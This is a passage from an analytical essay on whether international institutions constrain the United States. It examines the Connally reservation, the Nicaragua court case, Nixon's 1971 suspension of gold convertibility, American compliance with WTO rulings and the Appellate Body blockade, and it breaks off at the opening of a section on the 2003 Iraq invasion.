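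The breach is weaker evidence because "rules bind" also allows for many breaches. A hegemon that keeps 60% of its burdensome promises still breaks 40% of them. With these numbers, keeping one such promise counts slightly more than breaking two, but less than breaking three. A critic therefore cannot settle the matter by citing one famous violation.

The calculation assumes that an observer knows when the stakes were high. If a historian thinks there was only an even chance that they were, compliance favours "rules bind" by only about 1.5 to 1, instead of 6 to 1. The evidence from a breach weakens much less, from 2.25 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1, because under either hypothesis most breaches happen when the stakes are high. Defenders of self-binding therefore need documents showing that leaders wanted to break a rule and decided against it more than their critics do.

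Cases are also not always independent, so five disputes over the same steel tariff, for example, should not count as five tests. And if the view that hegemons comply when little is at stake also allowed for 30% compliance at high stakes, one case of high-stakes compliance would favour the self-binding account by only 2 to 1. The exact ratios matter much less than the fact that compliance at low stakes does not favour either account.

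### How to draft a cheap promise

Governments can decide in advance how tightly a rule will bind them. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to stop constant cheating, but low enough that they can still give in to a powerful industry when they need to. A hegemon can go further and write its exceptions into the commitment, as the United States did with the Security Council veto.

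The United States did so more subtly at the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague. Under the court's statute, a state may accept its jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. President Harry Truman made this declaration in August 1946, after the Senate approved it by 60 votes to 2. The draft already excluded matters within American domestic jurisdiction, but would have left the court to decide which matters those were. Tom Connally, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, persuaded the Senate to add "as determined by the United States of America".

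This was the Connally reservation, and its eight words let the American government decide for itself whether the court could hear a case. Connally worried about disputes over immigration, tariffs and the Panama Canal. If a case threatened serious harm to American interests, the government could call the matter domestic and still keep to the letter of its promise. In the terms used above, the reservation reduced *g*, because the country could often get what it wanted without breaking the rule.

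The Connally reservation made the court less threatening to Americans but also less useful to them. The court applies such reservations reciprocally, so any country that the United States sued could invoke the same reservation. In 1957 the United States sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board. Bulgaria invoked the reservation, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

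The declaration contained another exception, for some disputes under treaties with many members. The United States also made the seemingly harmless promise to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

### Nicaragua and the six months' notice

In early 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency organized the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. The Reagan administration was also arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. On 6 April, expecting a lawsuit, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the American declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued on 9 April.

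American lawyers argued that Nicaragua had never validly accepted the court's jurisdiction, and that Shultz's letter had excluded the case in any event. In November 1984 the judges rejected both arguments, the second because the United States had promised six months' notice and had given only three days. The lawyers had not relied on the Connally reservation, presumably because few people would have accepted that mining another country's harbours was a domestic matter.

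The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985 and gave notice in October that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had violated international law by mining the harbours and by training, arming and supplying the Contras, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The exception for multilateral treaties kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, but they found similar prohibitions in customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally accept as binding.

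That autumn the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance. That same year, Congress approved $100 million for the Contras, most of it military aid. A new Nicaraguan government, on much better terms with Washington, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid the compensation.

The Reagan administration accepted a broken promise and a defeat in court rather than give up a policy it cared about. It had already ended the mining when the court issued an interim order against it in May 1984, after an outcry in Congress in which the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. The administration therefore appeared to comply with the order, but obeying it required no further concession.

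Nicaragua was outside Ikenberry's bargain among the industrial democracies, so the case is only limited evidence against his theory. But American allies belonged to the same court, and they could see how little the court restrained the United States when the two disagreed about the use of force.

American policy towards the court has not always been hostile since then. In 2004 the judges ruled that the United States had denied Mexicans on death row their right to contact their consulate. The following year George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, and a week later his administration left the agreement that had given the court jurisdiction over such disputes. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that Bush had no power to give the order. He had tried to comply with one ruling while preventing similar ones, much as a government would if it were managing the burden of its commitments.

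### When a cheap limit becomes costly

The selection explanation has a weakness, because governments choose treaties based on what they expect. Article VIII is permanent, and Simmons points out that over thirty to fifty years a government will probably meet occasions when restrictions would be convenient. Although a state can reject rules it already dislikes, it may later face a crisis or an election that nobody foresaw. If it keeps its promise after such a change, the fact that the promise once looked easy to keep no longer explains much of its compliance.

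Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, tested this idea by treating a shift from right to left in a country's executive as a change in national preferences about open capital markets. Such shifts weakened the effect of Article VIII, but it remained significant. This is better evidence of binding than a simple comparison of signatories and non-signatories, because a new government inherits a promise it might never have made. However, the evidence concerns countries in general rather than hegemons in particular, and a change of party does not always make a rule burdensome to keep.

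The most useful US cases are those in which the country accepted a limit when doing so required little sacrifice, and later events made the limit burdensome. Records from the time should show that American leaders saw a real advantage in breaking it. It also matters whether they had a lawful way out, because a government that uses an exception keeps its promise without giving up much. The notice period in the 1946 declaration meets these conditions. It looked harmless for almost forty years, but when it became a serious inconvenience in April 1984, it did not restrain the United States.

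One such failure is weak evidence, as the worked example shows, and a search for cases can easily overrepresent failures, because a government that breaks a rule usually makes news, while one that quietly abandons a plan because of a treaty may leave only a few memoranda. The American promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold is one of the better-documented cases. It cost the United States little in 1944, when the country held most of the world's monetary gold, but had become very expensive by 1971.

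## The dollar and gold in 1971

The Bretton Woods conference of July 1944 set up a system of fixed but adjustable exchange rates. Each member of the International Monetary Fund declared a par value for its currency and promised to keep the market rate within 1% of it. A country with a lasting imbalance in its payments could change its par value after consulting the Fund. Most governments kept their promise by buying and selling dollars. The United States instead bought and sold gold at $35 an ounce in dealings with foreign governments and central banks, as the treaty allowed.

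The system was slow to start. The main European currencies became freely convertible only at the end of 1958, and by then the United States was already losing gold.

### A promise larger than the gold behind it

Other countries needed dollars for trade and for their reserves, and American payments deficits supplied them. But each dollar in a foreign central bank was a claim on American gold. The economist Robert Triffin described the dilemma around 1960. If the deficits stopped, the world would run short of reserves, and if they continued, people would eventually doubt that the United States could redeem its dollars for gold.

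Foreign dollar claims overtook the American gold stock in the early 1960s. By the end of the decade, according to *The Nixon Shock after Forty Years* (Irwin 2012), foreigners held nearly $50 billion and the United States had about $10 billion in gold, or 20 cents' worth for each dollar. The Treasury would have had to raise the price of gold from $35 to about $175 an ounce to cover every claim with that gold.

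The most direct way to protect the gold was to raise interest rates, but the Federal Reserve feared this would cause a recession. American presidents thought devaluation humiliating, and their officials expected other countries to devalue by the same amount, which would have left exchange rates unchanged. The surplus countries could have raised the value of their currencies instead, but most did not want to hurt their exporters.

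American governments therefore relied on smaller measures. They taxed purchases of foreign bonds, limited corporate investment abroad and negotiated payments from West Germany to offset the cost of keeping troops there. From 1961 they also joined other central banks in the Gold Pool, which bought and sold gold to hold the private market price near $35 an ounce. The pool broke up in 1968. Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017), in *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, trace its collapse to Britain's devaluation in November 1967, which set off heavy speculation, and to American policies that were inflationary and not credible enough.

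These measures are the best evidence for self-binding in the episode. They restricted trade and investment that American leaders wanted to make freer, and forced those leaders to consider the balance of payments when deciding where to station troops. Trachtenberg writes that officials came to regard the system as a straitjacket. He means this as a criticism of Bretton Woods, but it also suggests that the gold promise restrained the United States for about a decade.

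The restraint had limits. In *Closing the Gold Window*, Gowa (1983) finds that presidents refused to let the deficit constrain their main foreign policies. Allies also bore some of the burden. French critics complained that Washington treated requests for gold as unfriendly and pressed West Germany, which depended on American protection, to keep its dollars. In January 1969 an advisory task force told president-elect Richard Nixon that the dollar was already inconvertible in practice. That was an exaggeration, since France was still obtaining gold in August 1971, but it shows that Nixon's advisers thought little was left of the promise to convert dollars into gold.

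### Camp David and the Smithsonian

In June 1969 a group of officials under Paul Volcker, the Treasury's under secretary for monetary affairs, gave Nixon a paper with three options: devalue the dollar, immediately stop selling gold, or negotiate gradual changes with other countries. Gowa regards the first two as straw men, included to make the third look sensible. None of the options included slowing the American economy or cutting commitments abroad, which might have made the promise to sell gold easier to keep. Nixon chose negotiation, though the paper had warned him that he might soon have reason to suspend gold sales anyway.

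The next Treasury secretary, John Connally (not Tom Connally, the senator behind the 1946 reservation), took office in February 1971 and was less patient. In May his department prepared a paper called "Contingency", which proposed using the currency crisis to extract concessions from the allies. According to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*, a State Department guide to the documents, the proposed means included suspending gold sales, restricting trade and cutting American troop numbers in Europe and Japan.

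By July the United States was heading for its first annual trade deficit since the nineteenth century. On 6 August a congressional subcommittee declared the dollar overvalued, and the following week foreign central banks had to buy about $3.7 billion to stop their own currencies from rising. Nixon called his economic advisers to Camp David for the weekend of 13 August. That Friday the British asked for a guarantee on the value of some of their dollars, but the message reached Nixon's officials as a request for $3 billion in gold. Later accounts sometimes blame this request for the decision, but Nixon had called the meeting the day before.

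At Camp David only Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, strongly opposed closing the gold window, the Treasury's sales of gold to foreign authorities. Participants argued more vigorously over a 10% surcharge on imports. Connally wanted it as leverage because he doubted that ending gold sales would be enough to make other governments revalue. Economists at the meeting objected that a tariff would tend to strengthen the dollar, when the purpose was to weaken it. Nixon, who had already said the tariff "delights me", asked whether other countries could retaliate. His adviser Peter Peterson told him that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did not allow retaliation if the United States was acting to protect its balance of payments, and Irwin thinks this answer settled the matter.

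Nixon announced both measures on television on Sunday 15 August. He had not invited the State Department or the National Security Council to the meeting, and their staffs apparently did not know it was taking place. He had not warned the main trading partners either. The allies had no more notice of the most important monetary decision since the war than American television viewers did, although Ikenberry thinks institutions give weaker states a voice.

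The allies had more influence over the negotiations that followed. Connally opened by demanding that Japan raise the yen by 24% and West Germany the mark by 18%. He also wanted freer access to foreign markets and larger allied contributions to defence, as part of a plan to improve the American balance of payments by $13 billion. Japan resisted, and France refused to let the franc rise unless the United States formally devalued the dollar against gold, which Nixon had sworn not to do. In December Nixon gave in to France's president, Georges Pompidou, at a meeting in the Azores.

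Ten leading economies completed the bargain at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 17 and 18 December. The official dollar price of gold rose to $38 an ounce, which lifted the franc and the pound by 8.57% against the dollar. The mark rose by 13.57% and the yen by 16.9%. Nixon removed the surcharge two days later, but the Treasury did not resume gold sales. Nixon had presented the suspension as temporary, but by early November he was telling his advisers to assume that convertibility would not return.

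The new rates did not last. Britain let the pound float in June 1972, the United States devalued again in February 1973, and by March the major currencies were floating against the dollar.

### A broken rule or an impossible one?

*Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'* (Schenk, 2021) describes how Nixon suspended the dollar's convertibility into gold and used trade restrictions to make other countries adjust their exchange rates. On this reading, the United States wrote a rule, benefited from it while gold was plentiful, and dropped it when it became a burden. The legal position supports this reading, because IMF members had to keep their currencies near par or deal freely in gold, and after 15 August the United States did neither.

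Many economic historians blame the collapse more on the system's design than on the United States. Barry Eichengreen, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought the collapse was inevitable because the system had no workable way to correct lasting imbalances, and was surprised that it survived so long. Francis Gavin argued that governments were pursuing four incompatible goals: fixed exchange rates, full convertibility, free trade and control of their own economies. In his account, the system began to break down as soon as the Europeans restored convertibility. If they are right, the American breach in 1971 is weaker evidence about American intentions, because even a very conscientious hegemon would eventually have failed.

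The Bretton Woods system was doomed only if governments insisted on controlling their own economies. The United States could have kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold for longer by accepting higher unemployment, or tried to renegotiate it earlier by devaluing the dollar. It also still had about $10 billion in gold when it stopped selling. Bordo (2017), in *The operation and demise of the Bretton Woods system*, gives the most balanced verdict, that the system failed both because of its structure and because important members would not follow its rules. The two causes are hard to separate, since a rule that demands more than democratic governments will tolerate is badly designed.

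Gowa explains that the United States would not follow the rules because Nixon's officials agreed that the country's freedom to run its own economy mattered more than keeping the monetary system going. When someone raised the balance of payments at a meeting in November 1970, Nixon complained that nobody was worrying about unemployment, and he pressed Burns for easier money before the 1972 election. Bordo notes the irony that the Treasury's temporary measures in the 1960s, which were meant to save the system, took the pressure off the Federal Reserve and left it free to follow the inflationary policies that destroyed the system.

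This is awkward for Ikenberry's idea of lock-in, because the gold promise had few domestic defenders. Gowa writes that Congress paid much more attention to tariffs, whose effects any manufacturer could see, and that few members were equipped to ask whether the country should keep selling gold. Americans attached some prestige to the $35 price, which helps explain why presidents feared devaluation. Nixon avoided this problem by presenting the decision as a defence of American jobs. A Harris poll found that 71% of Americans approved of the surcharge.

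### What outlasted the gold promise

Institutionalists can answer that the rest of the order carried on. The Fund kept its members after losing its central rule, and its annual meeting set up a reform committee in September 1972. Congress had been considering a bill that would have cut imports by about a third, but the bill faded away after the devaluation, and in 1974 Congress gave the president authority to negotiate lower trade barriers. Volcker later argued that devaluation had been the best defence against protectionism. A Foreign Service Journal review (2022) of Jeffrey Garten's book on the Camp David weekend reports a similar judgement, that the United States had to give up its postwar dominance and share responsibility with its allies.

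Trachtenberg doubts that the monetary system had done much for trade. He uses a standard index of openness, a country's imports plus exports divided by its gross domestic product.

| | Start of the 1960s | End of the 1960s | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22.45 | 23.75 | 61.49 (2008) |
| United States | 9.1 | 10.5 | 31 (2011) |

The index barely moved in the decade when Bretton Woods worked as designed. The American figure nearly doubled to 20.5 in the 1970s. Trachtenberg's explanation is that fixed rates gave governments a reason to restrict imports and investment, because they had few other ways to reduce a deficit, and that floating rates removed much of that reason.

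The figures are good evidence against the officials' prediction that floating rates would wreck world trade, but weaker evidence that the end of Bretton Woods caused the later growth. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which raised the value of trade relative to output, and container shipping, tariff cuts and China's entry into world markets all contributed before 2008. Trade also grew quickly in the 1960s, but the index stayed almost flat because output grew quickly too.

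Even on a cautious reading, open trade did not depend on the American promise to sell gold. This supports the claim that the liberal order was robust, but it is less helpful to the self-binding account. If the order did just as well without one of its leader's most explicit commitments, that commitment probably did not hold it together. The Fund's survival is also weak evidence that it could restrain the United States, which remained its most powerful member under rules that were now less demanding.

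### Who could make the United States pay?

In 1971 *g*, the American gain from breaking the promise, was large. The United States kept its remaining gold, got a cheaper dollar and no longer had to fit its interest rates to a fixed price of gold. George Shultz, who attended the Camp David meeting and later became Treasury secretary, said the aim of leaving the old system was to give the United States the same freedom over its exchange rate that other countries had.

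There is separate evidence that the loss, *L*, was small and that officials knew it. Gowa points out that the Europeans' only serious leverage was their right to exchange dollars for gold, and that they would lose this right if they all used it. The Nixon administration understood this in 1969. Foreign central banks could have sold their dollars instead, but that would have pushed the dollar down, as the United States wanted, and hurt their own exporters. Japan's central bank supported the dollar even after the breach, buying $1.3 billion in the first two days after Nixon's speech to hold the yen down.

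The United States did face some consequences for the breach. Burns showed Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a list of retaliatory measures that the main trading partners were planning, and Kissinger began pressing Nixon to settle. Shultz and his colleague Kenneth Dam believed that the dollar would have fallen further without Kissinger's intervention, and Volcker thought the final realignment was much smaller than the country needed. The breach may also have damaged American credibility in ways that are harder to measure, although central banks still hold more dollars than any other currency.

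Most of this pressure concerned the surcharge. The European Economic Community complained to the GATT, and Denmark introduced a surcharge of its own. A GATT working party found the American surcharge inappropriate, even though the Fund had judged it within the bounds of what was necessary. The partners could threaten to tax American exports until the surcharge ended, but they had no comparable threat to reopen the gold window. The surcharge lasted four months, while the suspension of gold sales became permanent. This difference fits the idea that the United States responds to the penalties its partners can impose, but the comparison is imperfect because Connally had always meant to trade the surcharge away.

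## United States compliance with adverse trade rulings

In 1971 other governments had no agreed way to penalize the United States for breaking a promise. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT's work in January 1995, created one. Any member can bring a case against any other, the accused government cannot refuse to take part, and a winner can eventually tax the loser's exports. The United States has lost dozens of cases and has changed its laws or regulations after most of them. No other part of the postwar order offers better evidence that an institution limited the United States.

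American negotiators wanted the WTO's dispute system because a government that lost a case under the GATT could block the ruling. The United States had responded by punishing countries that it judged to be breaking the rules, over strong objections from Japan and the European Community. *Supplying Compliance* (Brewster and Chilton 2014) describes the WTO system as a compromise that gave the United States rulings that losers could not block and gave its partners a ban on unilateral punishment. This comes close to the exchange that Ikenberry describes. Members of Congress noticed that the rulings would also apply to their own laws. Senator Robert Dole proposed that American judges review each defeat, and that Congress be able to consider leaving the WTO if its tribunals had exceeded their powers. His bill failed, and Congress accepted the new system as part of a larger trade package.

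### From complaint to retaliation

1. The complaining government asks for consultations, and the two sides have at least 60 days to settle.
2. If the talks fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case and rules on it.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven members, who sit in threes.
4. The WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the ruling unless all of them object. The winner would have to vote against its own victory, so adoption is practically automatic.
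5. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, typically 12 to 15 months.
6. If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has done enough, a compliance panel decides, and either side can appeal again.
7. If the loser still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Arbitrators can set the maximum amount, and neither side can appeal their figure.

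When WTO arbitrators set the level of retaliation, they count only the winner's current losses. The loser owes nothing for the years it kept the illegal policy, so it has a reason to prolong the case. Retaliation also hurts the winner, because its consumers pay the higher tariffs. WTO rules treat compliance as the preferred outcome, but in practice a government can keep its policy and accept the retaliation.

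### How often the United States complied

Brewster and Chilton made the most careful count, reviewing all 113 complaints that other WTO members filed against the United States before 2012. They merged duplicates and excluded cases that the United States had won or settled or was still fighting, which left 37 defeats. By early 2012 the United States had complied in 24 of them, on average 1,022 days after the complaint, and the other 13 remained unresolved.

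They used a strict definition of compliance, counting a case as unresolved if the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still listed it as pending, even if the United States had changed part of the policy. The United States had done nothing in only three of the 13 unresolved cases. It therefore complied fully in 65% of all cases and took at least some action in 92%.

The lists show the backlog of unresolved cases, not the rate of compliance. *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Grimmett 2010) listed 10 unresolved American cases in January 2010. The March 2011 edition listed 11, and the April 2012 edition listed 14. The backlog grew because the United States lost new cases faster than old ones were resolved.

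Counts of defeats are more recent but reveal little about compliance. Kucik, in *The Crisis in Geneva*, found that other WTO members had sued the United States 154 times in 25 years, more often than they had sued the European Union or China. According to Public Citizen (2019), a campaign group critical of the WTO, the United States had lost 71 of 79 cases brought against it. Governments mostly bring cases they expect to win, and defendants of every nationality usually lose, so this loss rate of about 90% does little to show that the United States was treated unfairly.

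The United States seems to have given up little by complying with adverse rulings in the WTO's first five years. GAO (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, found that none of the changes the United States had made after losing a case had yet had a major effect on policy or commerce. This fits the view that a hegemon accepts only limits that do it little harm. But GAO expected a recent ruling against American export tax breaks to be much more expensive, and several later cases were expensive too.

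### Six disputes

| Dispute | Main ruling | Retaliation | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export tax breaks | February 2000 | Up to $4.04 billion a year; the EU began in March 2004 | Congress repealed them in October 2004 and ended the last exceptions in May 2006 |
| Byrd Amendment | January 2003 | Eight members won the right to retaliate; the first began in May 2005 | Congress repealed it in February 2006, but some payments continued |
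| Steel tariffs | November 2003 | The EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of goods | Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003 |
| Cotton subsidies | March 2005 | Brazil planned $829 million for 2010 | The United States paid Brazil $147.3 million a year from 2010, then $300 million in 2014 |
| Online gambling | April 2005 | $21 million a year for Antigua, which did not use it | No change in the law |
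| Meat labels | June 2012 | About $1 billion a year for Canada and Mexico | Congress repealed the beef and pork rules 11 days after the award |

The steel case is the most famous, though not quite the best evidence. In March 2002 George W. Bush imposed emergency tariffs of up to 30% for three years. Special rules for such tariffs allowed the European Union to retaliate within days of a final ruling, and its list of targets included citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the 2004 election. Lobbying by American manufacturers that bought steel gave him a second reason to drop the tariffs. He withdrew them on 4 December 2003, about 15 months early, saying that economic circumstances had changed. Nobody could claim compensation for the 21 months they had been in force.

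Congress made a bigger concession when it changed the tax code in response to a WTO ruling against tax breaks for exporters. The tax breaks saved American exporters several billion dollars a year, and Congress first replaced them with a similar scheme, which the WTO also rejected. The European Union then put a 5% tariff on a long list of American goods and raised it by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the scheme seven months after the tariffs began, though the same act partly offset the loss by giving manufacturers a new tax deduction.

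The Byrd Amendment of 2000 gave the money from anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices) to the American companies that had requested the duties, so they gained both protection and cash. Eleven WTO members complained, and arbitrators let eight of them retaliate by up to 72% of the payments funded by duties on their goods. The case is a good counterexample to Schweller's dilemma, because the WTO's strength came from members other than the United States.

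In the cotton dispute with Brazil, Congress dropped one of the illegal subsidies in 2006 but did not want to rewrite the rest before the next farm bill. Brazil threatened to raise tariffs and suspend American patents and copyrights. The United States avoided this retaliation by helping to fund Brazilian cotton farming for several years, which allowed it to keep subsidizing American cotton.

Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American law shut out its online betting companies. Brewster and Chilton report that Antigua put its losses at $3.443 billion a year and that the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let the country suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Antigua received final authorization in 2013 but did not use it, and the United States kept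 its law.

### Does the winner's power predict the result?

The contrast between Antigua and the European Union suggests that the United States complies when the winner can hurt it economically. Brewster and Chilton tested this using the volume of American exports to the complaining country, a rough measure of how much trade that country could tax in retaliation. Export volume had no statistically significant effect on compliance, and neither did a military alliance with the United States or the complainant's level of democracy. The alliance and democracy results fit poorly with Ikenberry's account, since he would expect the bargain to work best among allied democracies.

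Only the need for a vote in Congress clearly affected whether the United States complied. It raised the probability of non-compliance by 42 to 63 percentage points, depending on the other variables in the model. Five of the seven cases that needed a vote were unresolved, compared with just over a quarter of the others. A president can change a regulation alone and has to deal with foreign governments regularly, whereas a senator may win votes by defying them.

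The result for retaliation is less conclusive than it looks. With only 37 cases, the test could easily miss a real effect, and a country's total imports are a poor measure of how much it can retaliate in one dispute. For example, the European Union won a case in 2000 against an American law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. Arbitrators valued the damage at about €1.2 million a year, so the European Union, though a very powerful complainant, could threaten almost no retaliation. Congress has not changed the law. Brewster and Chilton could not control for the value of a dispute, because arbitrators estimate it only in the few cases that reach retaliation.

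The order of events suggests that retaliation matters most when Congress has to act. Congress repealed the export tax scheme and the Byrd Amendment only after foreign tariffs had begun, and the meat labelling rules only after Canada and Mexico had won the right to impose retaliatory tariffs. Without such a threat, Congress often did nothing. In November 2026 American diplomats were still filing progress reports on a steel case that Japan, an ally and a major trading partner, had brought in 1999.

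Other governments could retaliate without a tribunal, but the WTO set a limit that both sides accepted, and the United States did not answer authorized retaliation with new tariffs. In April 2025, by contrast, China responded to American tariffs without WTO permission, and within days the United States had raised its tariff on Chinese goods to 145%. Retaliation that the hegemon tolerates is much more useful to its partners than retaliation that starts a trade war. In the terms used earlier, the WTO raised *L*, the loss from breaking a rule, by making retaliation safer for the countries that carried it out.

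### The end of the Appellate Body

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States kept this power when it gave up the power to block rulings. In 2016 Barack Obama's administration refused a second term to one judge, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. From 2017 Donald Trump's administration blocked every appointment. On 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

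American officials' procedural complaints were that the Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its own past decisions as precedents. Their main objection was that it had invented obligations no government had agreed to, especially in disputes about "zeroing".

Zeroing is a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. If a foreign company makes one sale in the United States at $10 below its home price and another at $10 above it, on average there is no dumping. American officials counted the $10 excess on the second sale as zero, so the company appeared to have dumped by $10 and had to pay a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice. The United States replied that the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept any permissible reading by national authorities. This was a respectable legal argument,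 and several panels had accepted it before the Appellate Body overruled them. Even so, in February 2012 the United States reached an agreement on the zeroing disputes and changed its method. This is some of the best evidence of costly compliance in the record.

Critics of the blockade answer that the United States could have had most of its procedural demands. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted rules restating the deadline and limiting the use of precedent. The United States rejected them because it wanted to know why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore the existing rules. Critics also point out that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise. Colombia made this argument for 132 members on 24 November 2026, when the United States blocked their proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional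 duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American diplomats replied that they had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and that the Appellate Body should not operate fully while members were still discussing reform.

Joe Biden continued blocking appointments to the Appellate Body for four years. Unlike American membership of UNESCO, this policy did not change with the president, which suggests that dislike of the Appellate Body extends well beyond one leader's beliefs. It also suggests that the rulings were a real constraint. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, yet two administrations were willing to make its victories harder to enforce to escape its defeats.

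A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The United States was the first to do this, in a dispute with India a week after the body stopped working. In September 2020 a panel criticized Trump's tariffs on China. AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020) reported that his administration called the WTO "completely inadequate" at holding Beijing to account. The administration appealed the following month.

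Governments had filed 25 of these appeals "into the void" by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), but many losing governments had chosen not to use the loophole. Some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, have set up an arbitration scheme to replace appeals among themselves. WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. That is a modest total for almost seven years, since members filed nearly 40 in 2018 alone, but much of the system still operates without American support.

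### Security as an exception

The GATT allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that this wording makes the exception self-judging, so no panel can review a measure once a government has invoked the exception to justify it. Like the Connally reservation of 1946, this reading would let the United States decide for itself whether an international tribunal can review its actions.

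In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel rejected the US view that panels could not check whether an emergency existed when a country invoked national security. In December 2022, panels applied the same reasoning to the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that Trump had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds, and found no emergency that would justify them. Biden's administration rejected the rulings and in January 2023 appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and so could not hear the appeals. Trump raised both tariffs in 2025, eventually to 50%.

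Bush and Biden both lost cases about steel tariffs, but only Bush lifted the tariffs. The rules had not changed much in the nineteen years between the rulings. By 2022, however, the United States argued that its policy was beyond review, and there was no working court of appeal to reject that argument. Retaliation had also become less effective. The European Union taxed €2.8 billion of American goods in 2018, and three years later it settled for a quota that exempted only part of its steel from the tariff.

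### The tariffs of 2025 and the American courts

In 2025 Trump imposed much broader tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate commerce in a declared emergency. The rates were up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, up to 145% on some Chinese goods, and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2026). China and Canada complained to the WTO within weeks, but the United States could have blocked any adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. American importers sued in US courts, where the government could not prevent a final decision.

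On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the act "contains no reference to tariffs or duties" and that no earlier president had read it to authorize them, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reported. The government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers. By late October customs officials had validated nearly $138 billion of refunds, a step that comes before payment, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026). The government is appealing orders that cover importers who never sued. It says it will obey the orders won by individual importers, according to Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026).

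The WTO has never imposed anything comparable on the United States. The most retaliation its arbitrators have authorized against American goods is $4.04 billion a year, in the case over U.S. tax breaks for exporters. WTO rulings also do not refund duties already paid.

Immediately after the Supreme Court's decision, Trump announced a 10% tariff on all trading partners under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Nixon's surcharge. Section 122 limits such measures to 150 days. The United States notified the tariff to the WTO's balance-of-payments committee, where some members questioned how serious the American payments problem was (EIN Presswire, *WTO members review temporary US import surcharges*, 2026). The US Court of International Trade ruled against the tariff in May, but an appeals court suspended the judgment. The tariff ended on schedule on 24 July (WTO,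 2026).

The administration then turned to Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It used the section to impose tariffs on 60 economies, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026), and importers are challenging these too. When Europe and Japan agreed to the WTO system, they wanted to end unilateral punishment by the United States, and Section 301 was its main tool. In 2000 the WTO adopted a panel report that let the law stand, largely because the United States had promised not to find other members in breach of WTO rules before a WTO tribunal had done so. American officials often answer that the practices they now punish fall outside those rules. Brazil, which faces additional tariffs of 25% and 12.5%, asked for a panel in November 2026. The United States objected, which can delay a panel only once, but it can still appeal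 the panel's decision.

American courts bound the president where the WTO could not, but they were enforcing domestic law rather than WTO commitments. The Supreme Court decided which branch may set tariffs, and Congress could lawfully restore every rate the Court struck down. Foreign governments also cannot use American courts to enforce WTO rules. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that American law prevails wherever the two conflict and that private parties cannot sue on the agreements. A trading partner that wants an American court to enforce a commitment needs Congress to write it into a statute, which a later Congress can repeal.

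## The 2003 invasion of Iraq without Security Council authorization

A government that wins a trade case against the United States can at least tax American exports, but it has no comparable remedy against an American war, because only the UN Security Council could order one and the United States has a veto there. The UN Charter forbids members to use force against other states except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Council authorizes force to restore international peace. In March 2003 this rule stood in the way of the invasion of Iraq that George W. Bush's administration badly wanted, since Iraq had not attacked the United States and the Council had not authorized a war.

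### From Resolution 1441 to the invasion

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council passed Resolution 678, which allowed states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to free it and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687, passed after Iraq's defeat, made the ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. UN inspectors supervised the disarmament until they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

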